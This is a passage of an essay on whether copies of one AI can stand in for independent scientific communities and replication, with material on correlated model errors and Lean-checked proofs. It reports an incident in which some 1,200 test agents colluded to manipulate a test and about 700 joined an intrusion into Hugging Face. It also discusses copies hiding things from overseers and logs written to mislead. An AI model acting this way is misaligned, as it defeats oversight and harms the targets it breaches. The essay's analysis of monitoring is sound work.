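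The best historical example given by Bisht and colleagues only partly supports their case. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have dismissed the pattern because it contradicted the model's training. But most human specialists dismissed it too. The finding survived because Shechtman could persist without their agreement, so the advantage came from having many independent scientists rather than from human judgement itself.

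The enzyme search is also some evidence against Bisht and colleagues, since the agent noticed an unexpected repeat and followed it up. However, this does not require a scientist to give up an accepted theory. Bisht and colleagues would still call Claude a "co-scientist" in that search, because people defined the problem and did the experiments. Their argument is about the design of current agents and does not rule out autonomous AI scientists. They recommend training agents against scientific simulations and giving them a lasting record of beliefs they can revise.

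King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is more optimistic. He thinks AI can already do each component of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. He led the work on Adam, a robot that by 2009 had chosen its own experiments on yeast genes, carried them out and revised the probabilities of its hypotheses, though in a very narrow field.

AI also lacks some of the limits that made human science collective, such as Jones's burden of knowledge. King points to Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected separate bodies of research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. The link was already implicit in the literature, but no individual could read all the relevant papers. An AI can read far more of them without tiring.

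Running a laboratory takes more than wide reading, though, and King thinks people are still better than AI at physical work, the unwritten skills of experiment, and recognising which questions are important. The laboratory results of 2026 fit his view. A system called Robin can interpret laboratory results and propose follow-up experiments, according to Clinical Laboratory International, and it suggested a treatment for a form of macular degeneration, an eye disease, but people had specified the problem and the criteria for success.

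Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project with even less human involvement. Two Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets. More than 20 per cent of the designs worked overall, but the rate for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. An AI that could predict those rates would need fewer tests, but for now somebody has to make the proteins and test them.

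Machines may take over much of this physical work. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment, with safeguards. The agents are also improving fast. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, against 24.7 per cent for Fable 5. The standard error was about 4 points for each model (figures from R&D World). This is a company's report on its own models, and the tasks were done by computer, so it is weak evidence about laboratory work. It is still a good reason not to assume that weaknesses found in one generation of agents will persist in the next.

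### More papers on fewer topics

AI may also be narrowing the range of topics scientists study, even while people remain in charge of the work. In a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million research papers, Qianyue Hao, James Evans and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with scientists collectively studying a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics and engaging with each other 22 per cent less.

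Bisht and colleagues, who cite these results, think AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data and an easily measured goal. A battery researcher might focus on how well a material conducts ions, which a model can optimise, and neglect whether a factory could make the material. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Scientists who adopt AI early may already be more productive or better funded, which would account for some of the difference in papers and citations. Most of the papers also predate the research agents of 2026.

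The narrowing of topics is small beside the individual gains, and is worrying mainly because the incentives favour it. A scientist who could publish three times as much with AI has little reason to avoid it for the sake of a slightly wider range of topics, and the same is true of her colleagues. In Zollman's model, a community can abandon a good idea if everyone relies on the same early evidence. If many scientists use similar tools to choose among similar problems, something similar could happen even without a single AI running their research.

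In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a flood of papers could slow scientific progress. They point out that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress did not speed up to match. They think human understanding is one bottleneck, and that AI may produce results faster than people can absorb them. Better prediction tools might also help scientists keep a mistaken theory for longer, as happened when astronomers improved their predictions by adding more circles to a model with the Earth at its centre.

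This argument applies better to human science than to a single AI researcher, which might not need people to understand each step. But people would need to understand the steps to object to them. If AI produces results faster than anyone can follow, many scientists may keep their jobs and their formal right to refuse, but fewer of them may know enough about the work to use that right.

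## Whether copies of one AI can replace independent replication

If AI produces results faster than people can follow, AI could check them too. A company with one very good AI researcher could have a thousand more copies repeat each piece of work. That might take hours, whereas human scientists often wait years for someone to repeat an experiment, if anyone does. But a thousand copies may be a much weaker check than a thousand independent scientists if the copies often make the same mistakes.

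### What replication catches, and how often it fails

Replicating a study means carrying it out again with new data, preferably by different researchers. A fluke will probably not appear a second time. A faulty instrument in the first laboratory can't affect measurements in the second, and a scientist who invented her data can't make someone else's equipment produce it. Replication also causes part of the delay that gives people a chance to notice a danger.

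In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Ninety-seven per cent of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would seldom produce. Only 36 per cent of the replications did, and their effects were about half as large on average. Andrew Tyner and colleagues later ran a larger project that tested claims from 164 papers in 54 journals across the social and behavioural sciences, and the claims replicated for about half of the papers. A failed replication doesn't prove the original wrong, since the second team may have been unlucky or done something differently, but these are poor results for work that had passed peer review.

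Sensational claims in physics get tested much faster. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a jar of heavy water. They gave few details, so other laboratories worked partly from news reports. A few announced confirmations, but a group at Georgia Tech withdrew its own within days because heat had caused false readings in its neutron detector. On 1 May, 39 days after the press conference, a team from the California Institute of Technology told the American Physical Society that it had found no fusion.

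On 22 July 2023 a South Korean group posted papers claiming that a lead compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure, meaning that it carried current without resistance. This time the recipe was public and the ingredients were cheap. By mid-August several laboratories had explained most of the evidence. The samples contained copper sulphide, whose resistance drops sharply at about the temperature the Korean group had reported. Pure crystals grown at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart were insulators.

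The first claim collapsed in five to six weeks and the second in three to four. The internet had made it far easier to share data by the time of the second, but people still had to bake samples and measure them. A thousand copies of an AI could have read the LK-99 papers in an afternoon, and some might have suspected the copper sulphide, but somebody would still have had to make samples in a furnace to test that suspicion.

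Most findings get far less attention than this. Matthew Makel and colleagues estimated in 2012 that only about 1 per cent of the papers published in 100 psychology journals since 1900 were replications. Peer reviewers also miss many errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of several medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers, who found three or fewer per paper on average. At Bell Laboratories, the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön published fabricated results in leading journals for several years, while other laboratories wasted time and money trying to reproduce them. He was caught in 2002 only after other physicists noticed identical noise in graphs supposedly from different experiments.

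Human checking often fails, and a thousand copies of an AI could improve on it without being perfect. They would be particularly good at dealing with flukes, because when a copy repeats an experiment on fresh samples, chance affects the new data independently, however similar the copies are. Small samples probably caused many of the failures in psychology, and an AI that routinely repeated every study with a larger sample would remove a lot of them.

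Copies are much less useful when the mistake is in a study's design or interpretation. Makel's team found that about nine in ten replications succeeded when they shared an author with the original study, compared with about two in three when they did not. An original author may be better at running the experiment, but she may also repeat her own mistake or want to be proved right. Copies of one AI have far more in common than co-authors do.

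### The effective number of independent checks

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* checkers each judge whether a result is sound, and score 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If their mistakes are independent, the variance of the panel's average score is one checker's variance divided by *n*. If the mistakes of every pair have a correlation of *r*, that variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times larger. The panel is then only as precise as this number of independent checkers:

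*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means one checker's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means the checkers always make mistakes in the same cases.

| Correlation *r* | 10 checkers count as | 100 checkers count as | 1,000 checkers count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A thousand checkers are equivalent to about 20 independent ones when *r* is 0.05 and about 3 when *r* is 0.3. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r* however many checkers the company adds, so at 0.3 a million copies would still count as about 3. Once a panel is fairly large, the only way to improve it much is to make its members less alike.

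The formula assumes that all the checkers are equally error-prone and that every pair is equally correlated. It also gives the precision of an average, not the chance that the majority is right. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) give this warning about their own use of the formula in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and add that a panel equivalent to 3.5 judges by this formula could not simply be replaced with 3.5 judges.

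For safety, the chance that at least one checker notices a problem may matter most, and the formula can give a badly wrong estimate of it. Suppose a thousand copies share a blind spot covering 5 per cent of errors, and each independently misses 10 per cent of the rest. Their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.31, so the formula counts them as roughly three independent checkers. But about 5 per cent of errors would get past all thousand copies, compared with about 0.3 per cent for three equally accurate independent checkers.

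The formula errs in the other direction when the pattern of mistakes is different. Suppose a quarter of errors are hard to see, and each copy has an even chance of missing a hard one and a 5 per cent chance of missing any other. The correlation is then about 0.28, nearly the same as before, but at least one of a thousand copies will almost certainly notice any given error. Someone would still have to pick out the valid objection from the false alarms. It therefore matters whether copies miss the same errors because those errors are hard to see or because none of the copies can see them, and a single correlation does not distinguish the two.

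### How alike the mistakes of language models are

Researchers have measured how often different models fail together, mostly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time in the 71-model collection, against the 33 per cent expected if models picked wrong answers at random. In the 349-model collection, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

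These are rates of agreement, so they can't go into the formula as *r*. Some of the agreement probably doesn't come from shared training, because a well-written exam question has a wrong answer that tempts almost everybody. More worryingly, the most accurate models agreed most on their mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever it matched the marking model's answer.

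*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the remainder by its maximum possible value. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

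They also found that models acting as judges favour models like themselves. A large model from the Qwen family marked as correct 71 per cent of answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent from a larger model in the rival Llama family. On a multiple-choice version of the same test, where the right answers were known, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. The preference for similar models remained across all nine judges after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

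*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the formula directly to nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models classified whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on about 9 per cent of those, compared with about 0.02 per cent if they had been independent.

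Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice as many as for the models. The comparison is imprecise because he drew ten labels at random from the pooled human answers, and those same answers defined what was correct. His results also do not measure how independent physicists are when they check each other. When Kohli told the models to reason step by step, their mistakes became more alike, and the correlation rose to 0.46. This counts against the hope that a model's inner debate will supply independent critics.

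Hossain and colleagues tested more recent models, including some of the strongest of 2026. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, and each judge chose the better of two answers. The judges' mistakes had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent judges.

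That last figure is uncertain (95 per cent range 0.42 to 0.68) because it rests on 400 comparisons, on which models this accurate made only about 30 mistakes each. But even the low end is higher than the correlation for the small models, and the figure was 0.60 on a second set of questions that were much harder for the three models. Some of the items may also have had debatable answers, which would make accurate models appear to share mistakes. The strong models shared few mistakes with the weak ones (a correlation of 0.07), so a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. Although this panel was more independent, its majority was right slightly less often than that of the three strong models, because the weak models were wrong so often.

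These comparisons are all between different models, and copies of the same model should be more alike. Hossain and colleagues trained one small model twice, changing only the random numbers used in training, and found a correlation between 0.36 and 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI to label products for online shops, made 21 judges by giving different instructions to models from several families. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At a correlation of 0.53, a thousand judges would count as fewer than two independent judges.

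None of these experiments closely resembles a research replication. Judging a sentence takes a few seconds, while an agent that repeats an experiment has to choose materials, write code and deal with unexpected failures. Small differences in how copies do this may lead them to different conclusions. The labs in Research City that disagreed about the 30 per cent saving in computation had never exchanged a message, according to Asaria and colleagues. This is modest evidence that similar agents can disagree when they work separately, but it does not show that they would disagree about an assumption they had all learned from the same textbooks.

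### Proofs that a computer has checked

A panel of similar judges may gain more from a different kind of check than from another judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the formula can fail to show this benefit because it averages over every case, while a new source of evidence may help only in a few cases where the panel is split. The paper mentions one system that consults a logic program whenever five language models divide three to two. The program doesn't choose answers by how right they sound, so there is little reason to expect it to share the models' mistakes.

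Proof assistants in mathematics are the best check of this kind. Lean, for example, has its own language for writing theorems and proofs, and a fairly small program checks the proofs. Anyone can rerun the check, and the result doesn't depend on whether the author is famous or whether the argument resembles others the program has accepted.

Many of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The release covers some very difficult subjects, including a case of the Hodge conjecture (a famous problem in geometry) and a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. If a specialist needed two weeks to referee each manuscript, one person would need nearly 28 years to referee all 722. Without formal proofs, it might be a very long time before anyone read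 most of them carefully.

Outside mathematicians have said much more about OpenAI's best-known result, which it announced a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, its speed becoming infinite in a finite time, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). About 10,000 agents had worked on the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

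OpenAI's proof lets an outside force, such as stirring, push the fluid, which the official problem statement allows. The statement offers four routes to the prize, labelled A to D, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have established C and D. The result leaves open whether a fluid can break down when nothing pushes it. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

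Mathematical bodies reacted favourably but carefully. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone and said the problem "may finally have been resolved". A day later the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. Neither statement is a full endorsement by specialists who have read the proof.

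In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed in a 79-page paper to have found a breakdown with no outside force. Hindustan Times reports that they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody could fully verify the claim. Buckmaster had earlier asked whether OpenAI's system had drawn on unpublished drafts that he and Alpöge kept in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said an internal investigation had ruled this out. A proof checker can't settle this dispute over where the ideas came from, because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

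Alpöge's other claim that day received a much more complete check. Working with Claude, he had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library certified the statement and the proof. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and that separate proof checkers then validated the proof. This check is closer to independent replication than checks by any number of extra copies of Claude would be, because different people had written the tools and the library.

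People who understand the subject need to read the statement separately, because a proof checker only confirms that the theorem typed into it is true. Suppose someone formalising the Navier–Stokes problem accidentally allowed the outside force to be infinitely strong. Lean might then accept a short, valid proof that doesn't solve the original problem. A mistake in one of the underlying definitions could be harder to spot. An AI that writes both the statement and the proof could introduce such an error by accident or on purpose. Fortunately, the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

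People also still have to work out why a theorem is true. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 per cent certain that Alpöge's proof was correct, but he noted that nobody yet fully understood it. Alpöge said he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Probably no human can yet explain the Riemann proof, but outsiders have much stronger reasons to believe it than they had to believe the classification of finite simple groups while that proof still had a gap.

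Formal checking removes most of the delay that checking used to involve, but the Clay institute still requires some. It considers a solution only once it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A required waiting period would also work for research that might be dangerous, because it could give people time to think after machines had finished checking. Waiting would set back a company racing its competitors, which is a good reason to doubt that one would adopt the rule voluntarily.

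Outside mathematics and software, no way of checking results works as well as Lean. A computer can confirm that the equations imply infinite speed, but not that they describe water, and they presumably stop describing it well before the speed becomes infinite. Finding out whether a drug works or a reactor design is safe requires measurements, and somebody has to trust the people or machines that make them.

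### The agents that acted together in July 2026

An independent check requires a checker whose interests, as well as mistakes, differ from the author's. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity test with some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised efforts to manipulate the test. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out about the test, as Törnberg recounts.

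We can't assume that the other 500 refused. Some may never have heard of the plan, and others may have been busy or may have helped in ways that did not count as taking part. A few may really have objected. What they did matters more for safety than how many there were, because an agent that quietly stays out of a bad project protects nobody. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project quietly, and his departure also did little to protect anyone.

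Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. So if any of the 500 did try to warn someone, the warning did not stop the others. If all 500 had known about the intrusion and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a person, the chance of at least one alert would have been more than 99 per cent. If no agent alerted anyone, perhaps few of them knew, or they had no way to reach a human, or nearly all of them shared a reluctance to report. The first two problems would be fairly easy to fix, but a shared reluctance would be a serious problem for any plan to have copies supervise copies.

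Over 40 per cent did not join in the incident, which counts against the simplest version of the fear about copies, that they will always decide alike. Agents with similar training can evidently behave differently when they see different things. But the groups became less independent once they could talk, because each message that reached hundreds of agents gave them something in common, much as shared results do in Zollman's model.

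Also, an agent in a hacking test has been told to break into things, so moving from one target to another may seem a smaller step to it than to a person. Agents asked to review a chemistry paper might behave much better. Still, a correlation of, say, 0.3 measured on ordinary review tasks could badly mislead someone who relied on it. Copies might disagree quite often about whether an experiment was sound, yet nearly always agree about whether to hide something from their overseers, if hiding it served a goal they shared. Catching deception depends on the second correlation, which multiple-choice questions do not measure.

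Human checkers have a protection against this because their interests are separate. The physicists who tested cold fusion worked for other universities, and refuting a famous claim could help their careers. A copy gains nothing from refuting another copy unless somebody arranges a reward, as Research City tries to do with its grants for sceptics. It is much less clear for an AI than for an ambitious young physicist whether such a reward creates different interests or only a different task.

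### Keeping a record that others can rerun

Defenders of a single AI researcher have a good reply, which is that its work can be recorded far more completely than a human community's, and then run again. Investigators found that Schön had deleted most of his raw data and had not kept proper laboratory notebooks. Honest scientists also leave gaps in their records. When Tim Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers on cancer, none was described fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors. They completed 50 experiments, from 23 papers.

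An AI researcher could keep every instruction, file, line of code and discarded attempt. Reports in Research City already give the source of every number. An outsider with such a record could return to the moment when the AI chose one hypothesis over another, change one thing, and let it continue, which is impossible with a human physicist. Törnberg suggests going further and treating publication as provisional. Agents would replicate results continuously, and each correction would be linked to the later work that depended on the mistake. In human science, researchers often keep citing a paper for years after a journal retracts it.

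Rerunning a study with a copy of the same AI is a weaker check than independent replication, though, because the same model with the same data will tend to make the same mistake. A perfect record of a biased choice may also make the choice look more careful than it was. A physical experiment can't be rerun from a log. And if the AI wanted to deceive its overseers, it might write its notes to mislead them.

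The logs are also far too long for people to read. According to OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the agents took about 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, sending 2.7 million messages and producing roughly 130 billion tokens. At around three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read it all. In practice another AI will read the logs and pass on a small part of them to people, so it again matters how alike the two AIs are.

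Complete records could at least help answer that question. An outsider could plant errors in an AI's past work, as Schroter's team did with the medical papers, and have a thousand copies review it. Recording which copies missed which errors would give *r* for that kind of research and show whether any errors got past all thousand. Repeating the test with a rival company's model would show how much using a different developer's model helps. Some of the planted errors would have to be ones that no current model finds, or the test would miss the shared blind spots that matter most. Human specialists would probably have to write those errors. The company would also have to give outsiders access to its records and models, and let them publish what they found.
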